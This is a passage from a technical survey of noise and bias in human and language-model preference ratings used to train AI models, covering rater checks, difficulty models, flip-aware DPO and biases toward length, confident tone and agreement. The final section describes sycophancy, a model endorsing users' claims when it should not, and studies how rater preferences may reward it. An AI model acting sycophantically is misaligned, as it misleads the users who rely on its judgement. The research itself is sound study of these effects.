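*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes another way to check raters when ChatGPT's users choose between two answers. Users know best what they wanted, but they have no reason to read carefully, and the company cannot test them with gold items because they write the prompts themselves. Cai and Li instead take the two answers from different models, one known to be stronger. An attentive user will prefer the stronger model's answers more often than not, while a careless user will pick each model about equally often.

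Let $\mu$ be the rate at which fully attentive users prefer the stronger model, and let $a$ be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin flips to 1 for full attention. The user picks the stronger model with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + a\,\big(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The calculation does not use the text of the prompt or answers. If $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 should pick it about 27 times. Each count typically varies by three or four, so 50 comparisons distinguish the two kinds of user fairly well.

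The formula has the same ambiguity as the Boltzmann-rational model. A fully attentive user with a $\mu$ of 0.6 picks the stronger model 60% of the time, and so does a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 and a $\mu$ of 1. Cai and Li suggest fixing $\mu$ using a few tens of comparisons labelled by experts. With 30 comparisons and a true value of 0.74, the estimate would typically be off by 0.08, a third of the 0.24 margin over chance that the formula depends on. But an error in $\mu$ doesn't change the ranking of users as long as the same value applies to everyone.

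A test of the method used 400 simulated users, who each made 50 comparisons. Their attentive choices came from a reward model and the rest from coin flips. Training on the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness raised the win rate over the untrained model. The size of the increase depended on which models generated the answers.

| $\mu$ | All users | Estimated attentiveness, best users | True attentiveness, best users |
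|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good, attentive and careless users both split their choices evenly, and the filter does nothing.

The simulation left out users whom the filter would misclassify in practice. Someone who asks about a subject on which the newer model has become worse will rightly prefer the older one, but the filter will classify that person as careless. Cai and Li recommend grouping users by the type of prompt they write when $\mu$ varies. The filter will also classify someone as attentive who likes the newer model's tone and never checks its facts. Filtering therefore tends to remove the feedback that would reveal a fault in the newer model.

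### Checking raters and paying them

A company that employs its raters can check them directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied how many checks this takes and how pay should depend on them. They assume that a rater judges an item carefully with probability $a$ and otherwise flips a coin. If an expert labels the same items, the rater and the expert agree at a rate of

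$$\frac{1 + c\,a}{2} \qquad\text{with}\qquad c = 4\,(p - \tfrac12)(p_e - \tfrac12)$$

where $p$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities that a careful rater and the expert prefer a given answer, and $c$ is an average over items. If both are 0.7 on every item, $c$ is 0.16. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and a coin-flipper 50%.

With such a small difference, expert checks are expensive. Liu and colleagues calculated how many items even an ideal test would need on four preference datasets. On three of them, the test would need 100 to 500 items per rater, because people's preferences on most pairs were close to even. A rater might label 1,000 pairs a week, so an expert who has to check several hundred of them could nearly do the whole job alone, and the expert's labels would need checking too.

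Their alternative is to show raters some pairs twice. If a careful rater guesses anew on a repeated pair with probability $\delta$, the two labels agree at the rate given above, with $c = 1 - \delta$. A $\delta$ of 0.2 gives 90% agreement for a careful rater and 50% for a coin-flipper. The error in estimating $a$ is proportional to $1/(c\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ checks, so the expert in the example would need at least 25 times as many pairs for the same precision.

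This advantage depends on $\delta$ being small. In the study of ChatGPT's use of personal details, the ten raters who judged pairs again after three days repeated their choice 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, this means $(1-\delta)\,a = 0.36$. The raters may have been careless on most items, or careful but inclined to change their minds on close calls. We can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

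A rater can be consistent and still be wrong. When a pair is shown twice in the same order, a rater who always clicks left gives the same label both times. Swapping the answers the second time exposes this position bias, because clicking left then selects the other answer, but it does not expose a rater who always picks the longer answer.

Careful rating takes effort, and the company cannot see how careful a rater is. In the second half of their analysis, Liu and colleagues compared two ways of paying raters. Under a bonus contract, the rater receives a base wage and a fixed bonus for agreeing on at least a set number of repeated pairs. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share of agreements. They measured how far each contract falls short of the best outcome for a company that could observe carefulness perfectly.

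With $n$ checks, the shortfall is proportional to $1/n$ for linear pay, which is the best rate any contract can achieve, and to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for a bonus. A hundred times as many checks would cut the shortfall to a hundredth under linear pay, but only to somewhat less than a tenth under a bonus. The bonus does worse because it rewards extra effort only near the threshold, so raters who are confident of passing or sure to fail have little to gain from taking more care.

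These theorems describe raters who choose only how much effort to make, but real raters can also choose a rule, such as always picking the longer answer. Following that rule takes almost no effort and earns the highest possible consistency score, whichever contract the company uses.

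## Errors that concentrate on difficult comparisons

A company that pays raters by how often they agree with an expert assumes that they all get equally hard work. Suppose a physicist judges answers with subtle mistakes and is right 69% of the time, while a layperson judges answers with obvious mistakes and is right 88% of the time. The layperson has the better record, even if the physicist would do better on both kinds of answer.

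Errors depend on both an item's difficulty, which raises the error rate of raters in general, and the rater's competence. Ratings can be used to separate the two only if raters are linked by shared items, directly or through other raters. Assigning items at random gives every rater the same mix of difficulty on average, which makes their records comparable, but it doesn't reveal which items are hard.

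### Competence times easiness

GLAD, which stands for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties, gives each rater $j$ a competence $\gamma_j$ and each item $i$ an easiness $\beta_i$, a positive number unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, set the probability of a correct label to

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_j \beta_i}}$$

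A competence of 2 for the physicist and 1 for the layperson reproduces the example.

| | Hard item (easiness 0.4) | Easy item (easiness 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicist (competence 2) | 69% | 98% |
| Layperson (competence 1) | 60% | 88% |

As an item's easiness approaches zero, every rater's accuracy approaches 50%. A rater's accuracy on an item does not depend on which label is true.

For comparisons, GLAD's formula is the Boltzmann-rational formula with easiness in place of the size of the gap between the scores. GLAD treats each item's easiness as a free parameter. If the criterion is accuracy, the two answers about Schrödinger's cat have scores that are far apart, but the pair is hard because one wrong word is easy to miss. The Boltzmann-rational model can fit frequent errors on that pair only by moving the two scores closer together.

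GLAD weights rater $j$'s vote on item $i$ by $\gamma_j\beta_i$, the rater's competence times the item's easiness. Easiness scales every vote on an item equally, so if the competences are known and both labels are equally common, difficulty affects how certain the result is but not which label is chosen. Modelling difficulty improves the labels only by improving the estimates of competence.

A simulation by Whitehill and colleagues shows how large that improvement can be. Fifty raters labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. All raters were always right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid-Skene model and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper reports 25 good raters for every bad one, but majority vote would make almost no mistakes with such a panel.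 With 25 bad raters for every good one, it should mislabel about 10.5% of the images, which is close to the reported 11.2%, so the printed ratio is probably reversed.

The Dawid-Skene model does worse because it averages each rater's accuracy over easy and hard images. The averages are 77% for bad raters and 97.5% for good ones, so the model gives a good rater's vote three times the weight of a bad one's. On the hard images, a good rater's vote should count 18 times as much.

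In a test on real data, 20 crowdworkers judged whether smiles in 160 photographs showed genuine enjoyment. GLAD agreed with two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, while majority vote agreed with them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Each photograph had about 22 labels, but preference data typically has one to six per pair. GLAD must estimate a difficulty for every item, and with so few labels those estimates would depend heavily on the prior.

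### Item response theory and rater severity

Psychologists have long used similar models to analyse school tests, under the name item response theory. In the simplest one, the Rasch model, the probability that student $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the student's ability and $b_i$ the question's difficulty. Test developers have an answer key and raters' employers usually don't, which is why Whitehill and colleagues describe GLAD as an unsupervised version of these models.

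The Rasch model subtracts difficulty where GLAD multiplies by easiness, and this changes what happens on very hard items. A student with an ability of 1 answers a question with a difficulty of 3 correctly only 12% of the time. That makes sense if students have to write down a number. But a rater who has no idea which of two answers is better can guess, and should be right half the time. A fuller version of the model therefore adds a guessing probability $\lambda_i$, as well as a discrimination $\delta_i$ that controls how sharply the item separates strong raters from weak ones:

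$$P(\text{correct}) = \lambda_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\sigma\big(\delta_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

When raters score answers one at a time, for example from 1 to 5, some are also stricter than others. The many-facet Rasch model, which Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, apply to ratings of summaries, includes this severity. The log-odds of a score of $c+1$ rather than $c$ are

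$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the summary, $\rho_r$ is the severity of the rater, $\delta_d$ is the severity of the criterion (such as fluency), and $\tau_c$ is the threshold between the two scores. Each additional unit of severity divides the odds of the higher score by $e$, or about 2.7.

Severity is different from competence, because a strict rater can rank answers perfectly. But if a strict rater scores the correct answer and a lenient one scores the wrong answer, the wrong answer may get the higher score. Comparisons have an advantage over separate scores because when one rater judges both answers, the rater's severity lowers both by the same amount and cancels out.

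### Why the Dawid-Skene model fails tests of fit

When some items are harder than others, raters are unanimous more often than they would be with the same average accuracy on every item. Five raters who are each right 80% of the time on every item, independently, will be unanimous on 33% of items. If they are instead right 99% of the time on half the items and 61% on the other half, their average accuracy is still 80%, but they will be unanimous on 52%. A model that ignores difficulty overestimates the raters' accuracy because of this extra agreement. In this example, the formula that derives accuracy from agreement between pairs of raters would give 86% instead of 80%.

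Han and colleagues looked for this trace in two datasets. In one, the same five dentists judged whether each of about 4,000 X-rays showed early tooth decay. In the other, nearly 200 crowdworkers judged about 3,000 pairs of sentences. The researchers fitted 18 models, simulated new ratings from each and compared the simulated vote counts with the real ones. A p-value near zero means the model hardly ever produces counts like the real ones. The table shows four of the results for the dentists.

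| Model | p-value, votes per rater | p-value, votes per item |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | 0.462 | below 0.001 |
| With difficulty | 0.468 | 0.218 |
| With difficulty and discrimination | 0.046 | 0.289 |
| With difficulty, discrimination and guessing | 0.120 | 0.01 |

The Dawid-Skene model reproduces how often each dentist reported decay, but not how the dentists' votes split on individual X-rays. Han and colleagues count the other three models as passing, though only the model that adds only difficulty passes comfortably on both measures. On the sentence pairs, the Dawid-Skene model again predicts too many split votes, and adding difficulty brings the predictions closer to the data.

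Every model that gave a dentist the same accuracy on decayed and healthy teeth failed, including one that modeled difficulty with GLAD's formula. GLAD's formula also failed when the researchers gave each dentist a separate accuracy for each kind of tooth, but their prior kept almost all the multipliers between 0.6 and 1.6, which left little room for items to differ in difficulty. The test therefore doesn't show whether difficulty is better multiplied or subtracted.

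A model can fit the votes well and still infer the wrong labels. If four of five dentists miss decay on an X-ray, the votes are the same as when one of five mistakenly reports decay in a healthy tooth. For this reason, Han and colleagues say their model infers "consensus categories".

### Competence that varies by subject

An item can also be hard for one rater and easy for another. Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, use the example of people looking for ducks in photographs. Some can tell ducks from geese and others can tell ducks from grebes, so only some of them mistake a goose for a duck.

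Their model describes an image by a list of attributes $x_i$, such as beak shape and plumage. Each rater $j$ has a weight for every attribute, collected in $w_j$, and a threshold $\tau_j$ for saying yes:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi(w_j \cdot x_i - \tau_j)$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Larger weights mean a more competent rater, and hard images are those close to the true boundary between yes and no. A rater whose threshold is in the wrong place will label images near the boundary consistently but wrongly.

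In simulations by Welinder and colleagues, GLAD did worse than majority vote when raters' thresholds varied widely, and the Dawid-Skene model got worse as the share of hard images grew. Their model did better than both on 200 photographs of two similar bird species.

Suppose a physicist rating text is right on 95% of physics items and 60% of history items, and a historian has the opposite record. If the subjects are equally common, both are right 77.5% of the time, and a model that gives each rater a single competence level treats a disagreement between them as a tie. But when they disagree on a physics item, the odds that the physicist is right are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6), or almost 13 to 1.

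In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied this in training, using a version of the Boltzmann-rational model in which a rater's competence depends on the pair being compared. Four simulated raters, each with a different specialty, compared the behaviour of programs learning to balance a pole on a cart or make a simulated figure walk. The table shows the average reward and standard deviation over five training runs.

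| Who judges each pair | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| A random rater | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The most competent rater for that pair | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The improvement is clear for walking and less certain for the pole, where results varied greatly between runs. It is also an upper limit, because the program was given each rater's true competence, which real developers have to estimate. Some pairs fell outside every rater's specialty. A request to a language model for software that complies with tax law could pose the same problem.

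### Error rates above and below one half

For difficult items, it matters most whether raters are still right more often than wrong. As with symmetric noise, extra labels help when the error rate is below one half, but make the wrong answer more certain when it is above.

Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on 60% of the items and 40% of the time on the rest. Majority vote then gives these results:

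| Labels per item | Items with the right majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 25 | 66% |
| Unlimited | 60% |

The first few labels help because they reduce errors on the easier items faster than they increase errors on the others. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, proved when this rise and fall occurs with two possible answers and derived a formula for the best number of votes, which gives five here. They also saw this pattern when GPT-3.5, an older language model, answered each multiple-choice question many times and they took the majority answer. Although the model was answering questions rather than rating answers, the arithmetic of voting is the same.

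Raters who know nothing can guess, so lack of knowledge alone cannot push the error rate above one half. A higher rate requires something that draws raters towards the worse answer, such as a confident tone combined with a fault that most raters miss. GLAD can represent an error rate above one half only if a rater has negative competence, and such a rater would be wrong more often than right on every item. The Rasch model without guessing can also represent it, but the votes alone do not show which items are affected.

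Many simulations of difficulty, including those by Gao and colleagues, stay below one half by design. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, simulated raters who say which of two preferences is stronger, for instance whether A beats B more clearly than C beats D. These raters are right with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m_s - m_w}{T}\right)$$

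where $m_s$ and $m_w$ are the score gaps behind the stronger and the weaker preference, and the temperature $T$ sets the amount of error. The closer the two gaps, the closer the error rate is to one half, but it never goes beyond.

Raising $T$ from 1 to 16 did not reduce performance. For pairs of preferences drawn at random, the trained model's accuracy on test comparisons rose from 67.2% to 69.5%, and its win rate against ordinary DPO rose from 56% to 59%. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to such errors. But at $T = 16$, when two gaps differ by four points, the label is right only 56% of the time. Unless the differences were much larger, most labels were nearly random, and the test may show only that these two measures depend little on the labels.

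### A flip rate for every pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* presents Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), which allows error rates above one half. It extends Christiano and colleagues' method of building a fixed flip rate into the loss by estimating a separate rate $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair $x$:

$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\big) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \varepsilon_x = \sigma(\omega \cdot h(x) + \omega_0)$$

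Here $p$ is the probability of the recorded choice according to DPO's scores, $h(x)$ is a list of features of the pair, and training adjusts the weights $\omega$ and $\omega_0$. The six features are the average and the absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities under the language model, and DPO scores.

When $p$ is 0.5, a label in ordinary DPO pushes the scores towards the recorded choice with a strength of 0.5. In FA-DPO, the strength is 0.4 if the estimated flip rate is 10% and zero if it is 50%. At 80%, the label pushes the scores in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.3, so the model learns to prefer the rejected answer.

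The labels alone cannot justify such a reversal, because a flip rate above one half produces the same data as a lower rate with the opposite preference. FA-DPO avoids this ambiguity by tying the flip rate to a few features and taking $p$ from the language model. The proof that it finds the right flip rates assumes that $p$ is already correct. In practice, a warm-up phase fits the flip model first, and then training alternates between the flip model and the language model. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

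The main experiment trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is the share of unaltered test pairs that the trained model's DPO scores rank correctly. The win rate is the share of its answers that another language model rates above those of the model before preference training.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
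| DPO | 68.22% | 51.87% | 64.35% |
| cDPO | 67.20% | 53.93% | 67.05% |
| rDPO | 70.13% | 47.67% | 57.80% |
| ROPO | 70.75% | 54.07% | 67.25% |
| FA-DPO | 73.05% | 70.77% | 69.80% |

FA-DPO lost about two points of accuracy, while the other methods lost 13 to 22. The gap in win rates was much smaller, and the win rates were erratic. DPO's rose from 56% with 20% of labels flipped to 64% with 40% flipped. With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO led DPO by 14 points in accuracy and 12 in win rate.

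The researchers chose these flips using a logistic model with randomly chosen starting weights. It computed a flip probability for each pair from the same features, and they reversed every label for which that probability exceeded 0.8. This reversed all the labels on one recognizable kind of pair and added no errors to the rest. If DPO learned the reversed preference on 40% of pairs, its accuracy would fall from 68% to about 54%, which is close to the observed result. rDPO cannot correct these flips because it assumes that flips are spread evenly across pairs.

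The experiment shows how much damage error rates above one half can do, but it is a favourable test of FA-DPO because one logistic model of the features generated the errors and another was used to detect them. The researchers made the task harder by giving the fitted model only the two length features. It still had the right general form and some of the right information, but it may have neither with real raters. On the original UltraFeedback labels, FA-DPO was 2.3 points more accurate than the next best method, while its win rate was about the same as DPO's.

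FA-DPO also cannot represent a rater's preference for longer answers, because its features include how much the answers differ in length but not which one is longer. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs with a large length difference, a rater who always picks it mislabels the other 40%, where the shorter answer is better. FA-DPO has to give all these pairs the same flip rate if their other features match. At best it would estimate 40%, which weakens the correct and incorrect labels equally and leaves the longer answer preferred in every pair.

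### What is hard for people and for language models

Language models now do much of the rating, and the cases that are hard for them may differ from those that are hard for people. Cong and colleagues examined this with 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people (three of them experts) and 17 language models scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

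The researchers fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to the scores from people and the scores from language models. For each summary and criterion, they then measured the average distance between the actual scores and those the Rasch model predicted, which they call residual hardness. A high value means that the scores remain erratic after accounting for the summary's quality and the raters' severity.

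The two groups' quality estimates correlated at 0.37, but their residual hardness correlated at only 0.15 over the 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion. Limiting the comparison to the three experts and the seven largest language models raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but the rank correlation for hardness was still only 0.09.

Part of the mismatch followed a pattern. The table shows the share of summaries whose hardness was above the group's overall median.

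| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Cong and colleagues suggest that language models struggle to check claims against a source, while people apply more varied standards of coherence. The largest of their language models has 14 billion parameters, so much stronger current models may behave differently. An average over three or eight people is also a noisy measure of difficulty, which weakens any correlation.

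Residual hardness mainly measures how unstable the scores are, so it can miss errors that raters share. If every rater overlooks a false claim in a summary, the summary can count as easy because the scores agree with one another and with the high quality that the model infers from them.

Even so, the results are a reason not to give each item a single difficulty for both people and language models, as GLAD would if both rated the same items. If a developer used human experts for the items that people find hard and a language model for the rest, the language model could be left with many of the factual checks on which its scores are least stable. Simple features of the article and summary, such as length and the number of digits, predicted somewhat better than chance which cases would be easy for people but hard for the language models.

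## Bias toward features of an answer

Content bias is a tendency to favour answers with some feature, such as length or a confident tone, more than the criterion warrants. Most raters will pick the worse answer only if something draws them towards it, which in the Schrödinger's cat example could be the faulty answer's length.

The simplest model of content bias adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula. Let $f_a$ and $f_b$ measure how much of the feature each answer has, and let $\theta$ be the strength of the bias:

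$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big((r_a - r_b) + \theta\,(f_a - f_b)\big)$$

Suppose the short correct answer again leads by one point, but the long answer is two units longer, where a unit might be ten words. With a bias of 0.8 points per unit, the extra length gives the long answer 1.6 points. A rater then picks the short answer with probability $\sigma(1 - 1.6)$, or 35.4%, instead of 73%.

Adding raters makes the effect of this bias worse. A majority of 25 independent raters would choose the correct answer 99% of the time without the bias, but only 6.6% of the time with it.

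### Why comparisons cannot reveal a shared bias

If all raters have the same bias, the terms inside the formula can be regrouped by answer:

$$(r_a + \theta f_a) - (r_b + \theta f_b)$$

This is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in which each answer's score is its true score plus $\theta$ times the feature. A reward model fitted to unlimited labels will learn that sum. With the short answer's length set to zero, the fitted scores are 2 for the short answer and 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 for the long one.

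Scores of 2 and 2.6 with no bias fit the labels exactly as well as scores of 2 and 1 with a bias of 0.8, or scores of 2 and 1.8 with a bias of 0.4. The labels would look the same whether raters found the extra detail useful or were fooled by it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that collecting more comparisons does not resolve this ambiguity.

Symmetric noise is detectable because the observed log-odds no longer add up along a chain of comparisons, but a shared content bias is not, because the Bradley-Terry model still fits perfectly. The bias can even make raters look more reliable. Two unbiased raters agree about the cat answers 61% of the time, but two raters with a bias of 2 agree 91% of the time, nearly always on the wrong answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly warns that quality control based on agreement does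 not remove biases that raters share because they work under the same conditions.

### Estimating bias from known features

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, proposed a model called FactorBT. It assumes that rater $s$ judges a share $g_s$ of comparisons on their merits and otherwise reacts only to irrelevant features:

$$P(a \succ b \mid s) = g_s\,\sigma(r_a - r_b) + (1-g_s)\,\sigma(w_s \cdot x)$$

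Here $x$ lists the features of the comparison, such as which answer is on the left, and $w_s$ describes how the rater reacts to each.

In FactorBT, a large difference in quality does not overcome the bias. A rater might judge 45% of pairs on their merits and pick the longer answer 95% of the time on the rest. When the short answer is better by one point, this rater picks it 36% of the time, about as often as the additive model's rater with a bias of 0.8. When it is better by four points, the FactorBT rater picks it only 47% of the time, compared with 92% for the additive model's rater.

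FactorBT assumes that the listed features have no bearing on the correct answer. This is clearly true of position on the screen but often not of length, so FactorBT would treat a justified preference for detail as a bias. An answer's length is also the same in every comparison, so its score can include part of the raters' reaction to length.

Bugakova and colleagues at the search company Yandex tested FactorBT on pages of search results. Raters compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth page for the same query, so Google should have won. The pages did not name the search engine, but the raters worked on Yandex's crowdsourcing site, and some recognized Yandex's design and favoured it. The researchers then added simulated raters who always chose the page on the left. Only FactorBT and plain Bradley-Terry still ranked Google first no matter how many they added.

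A second test compared Yandex's first page with Google's results for a slightly wrong query, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry". Half of the simulated raters always clicked left, and the other half always chose Yandex. CrowdBT, which has no term for bias, gave more stable results than FactorBT. But the raters who always chose Yandex were right every time, so this was a poor test of how well a model corrects for their bias.

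BARP, a method described in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), uses the additive model with a separate bias for each rater and replaces the feature with membership of a group. In the notation of Shejole and colleagues, with $\delta_a$ equal to 1 if $a$ belongs to the group and 0 if not, the formula is

$$P(a \succ b \mid s) = \sigma\big((r_a - r_b) + \theta_s(\delta_a - \delta_b)\big)$$

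A rater might be biased about a particular group, such as female job applicants or, in preference data, answers from one company's models. BARP found that some raters judging age from photographs of faces were wrong more often about men than about women, while others were wrong more often about women.

Without prior information about raters' preferences, BARP can estimate only the differences between their biases, although its developers say it needs no such information. Raters with biases of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4 produce the same data as raters with biases of −0.6, 0 and 0.6 if the group's true scores are all 0.8 higher in the second case. Choosing between these solutions requires another assumption, such as that the raters' biases average zero or that the groups are equally good on average. The developers tested BARP on simulated raters whose biases were spread evenly between −5 and 5, so the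 average was close to zero. The zero-average assumption fails when nearly all raters are biased in the same direction, as they may be about answer length.

The same problem arises when language models are the raters. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a Bradley-Terry model with terms for the answers' position and relative length, and for each rater's affinity for each model's answers, since language models may favour their own answers. If only one language model does the rating, its affinity for a model's answers cannot be separated from that model's ability.

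### What other information can separate bias from quality

Gold items can provide the missing information if the correct answer is longer on some of them and shorter on others. Suppose the correct answer is always better by one point, the lengths always differ by two units, and the bias is again 0.8. Raters will be right 93% of the time when the correct answer is longer and 35% of the time when it is shorter. In log-odds, these rates are 2.6 and −0.6. Half their sum is the quality gap of 1, and half their difference, 1.6, divided by the length gap of 2 gives the bias of 0.8. From the average accuracy of 64% alone, the raters would seem merely careless. The calculation assumes that the average quality gap is the same in both groups.

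Developers can also collect comparisons between answers of equal length, where the bias term is zero, so the labels reflect quality without the bias. These labels do not show how much credit a longer answer deserves for its extra detail, which developers still have to decide.

Researchers can address bias toward a feature by randomizing the feature itself, for example by rewriting the same answer in several tones. Placing answers on random sides of the screen does not help with bias toward length, because an answer has the same length on either side. Raters with different biases also help, but only if the developers know at least one rater's bias from another source, such as gold items.

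### Length

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge work on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written each piece to be excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers preferred the piece meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. But that piece was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers could have been responding to quality or length.

The researchers then reversed the difference in length. They left each excellent piece unchanged and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than it by about the same margin. Twelve of the lawyers who had judged the original pairs judged 300 of the new versions. Their preference for the excellent piece fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

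Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part $Q$ for quality and a part $L$ for length, assuming that the reversal changes only the sign of $L$:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

The solution is 7.0 percentage points for quality and 13.3 for length, so length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' original preference above chance. Using log-odds, as in the gold item example, gives nearly the same share. With only 12 lawyers, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval for quality's share is 6% to 57%.

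The result does not prove that the lawyers made errors, because some of the longer rewrites may really have been better. Yang and colleagues note that they may have contained more useful analysis. The size of the length difference also mattered little in the original comparisons. The lawyers chose the better piece 64% of the time when the lengths were closest and 66% when they were furthest apart. This suggests that they reacted to which piece was longer rather than how much longer it was, so a bias proportional to the length gap would describe their choices poorly.

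Language models used as raters also give longer answers higher marks. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking on one set of questions and between 1.66 and 3.00 places on a set of medical conversations. The study compared answers to the same question scored by the same rater, and controlled for position and for which model wrote the answer. But it did not vary length experimentally, so some of the longer answers may have ranked higher because they were more complete.

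Other studies of human raters find smaller effects. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) calls the effect of length in its human preference data consistent but modest, and finds that length alone does little to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 46 people also rated longer spoken answers higher, and differences in sound quality did not explain the higher ratings.

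Whether favouring length is an error depends on the criterion. A client may want a legal memo to cover unusual cases, which tends to make it longer. Favouring length is harder to defend if the criterion is safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, while preference was negatively associated with the qualities most important for safety.

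### Confident tone and formatting

An answer can sound certain without being right. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers gave explanations a hedged, neutral or confident tone by changing words such as "might" to words such as "definitely". They chose the tone at random, regardless of errors in the explanation, so tone carried no information about accuracy and any extra trust in the confident versions would be a bias. The paper cites earlier work in which confident wording raised trust even in wrong answers.

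Tone may also help explain why people find language models convincing. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared the advice quiz takers received from humans and from language models. The humans used hedging words about 40% more often than the models. The paper suggests that people trusted the models' confident style more, but the advice also differed in other ways.

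Tone also affects how language models score text. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested them as reviewers of scientific papers, using versions of the same paper that differed in wording. More hedging consistently lowered the scores, but adding emphatic words did not reliably raise them. A single "confidence" feature would miss part of this pattern, so developers may need separate terms for hedging and emphasis.

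Outside such experiments, hedges can be informative, and a rater may be right to take them into account. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted what an AI partner told them. When the researchers placed hedges on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change on the correct turns. When the system decided where to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on wrong turns. Acceptance of the correct turns it hedged fell from 87% to 49%, although the overall differences in this condition were not statistically significant.

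Distrusting hedged answers makes ratings more accurate when hedged answers are more likely to be wrong, and less accurate when they aren't. In training, raters who mark down every hedge also reward the model for hiding real uncertainty, even when the criterion includes honesty about what the model doesn't know.

There is less evidence on formatting. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare chatbots. It warns that some users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully, but it does not measure the effect of formatting. It argues that many such effects reflect ordinary human judgement rather than annotation errors. For example, a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, so a cook has good reason to prefer it, though numbering can also make a weak argument look organized. The paper also notes that a model's response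 speed can influence votes, which is an error if the question is which text is better.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user says or believes when it should not. A common explanation is that raters reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three datasets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers playing users, Chatbot Arena from people comparing models on a public website, and Community Alignment from raters in five countries. A language model scored each answer on a seven-level scale, from strongly challenging the user's claims to explicitly validating them, and judged whether the claims were valid.

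| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agree equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between "more" and "less", all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
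| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is not an error, because an answer should agree with a true claim. The clearest sign of a harmful bias is the 23.4-point gap in favor of more agreeable answers to invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena. For such claims, raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answers.

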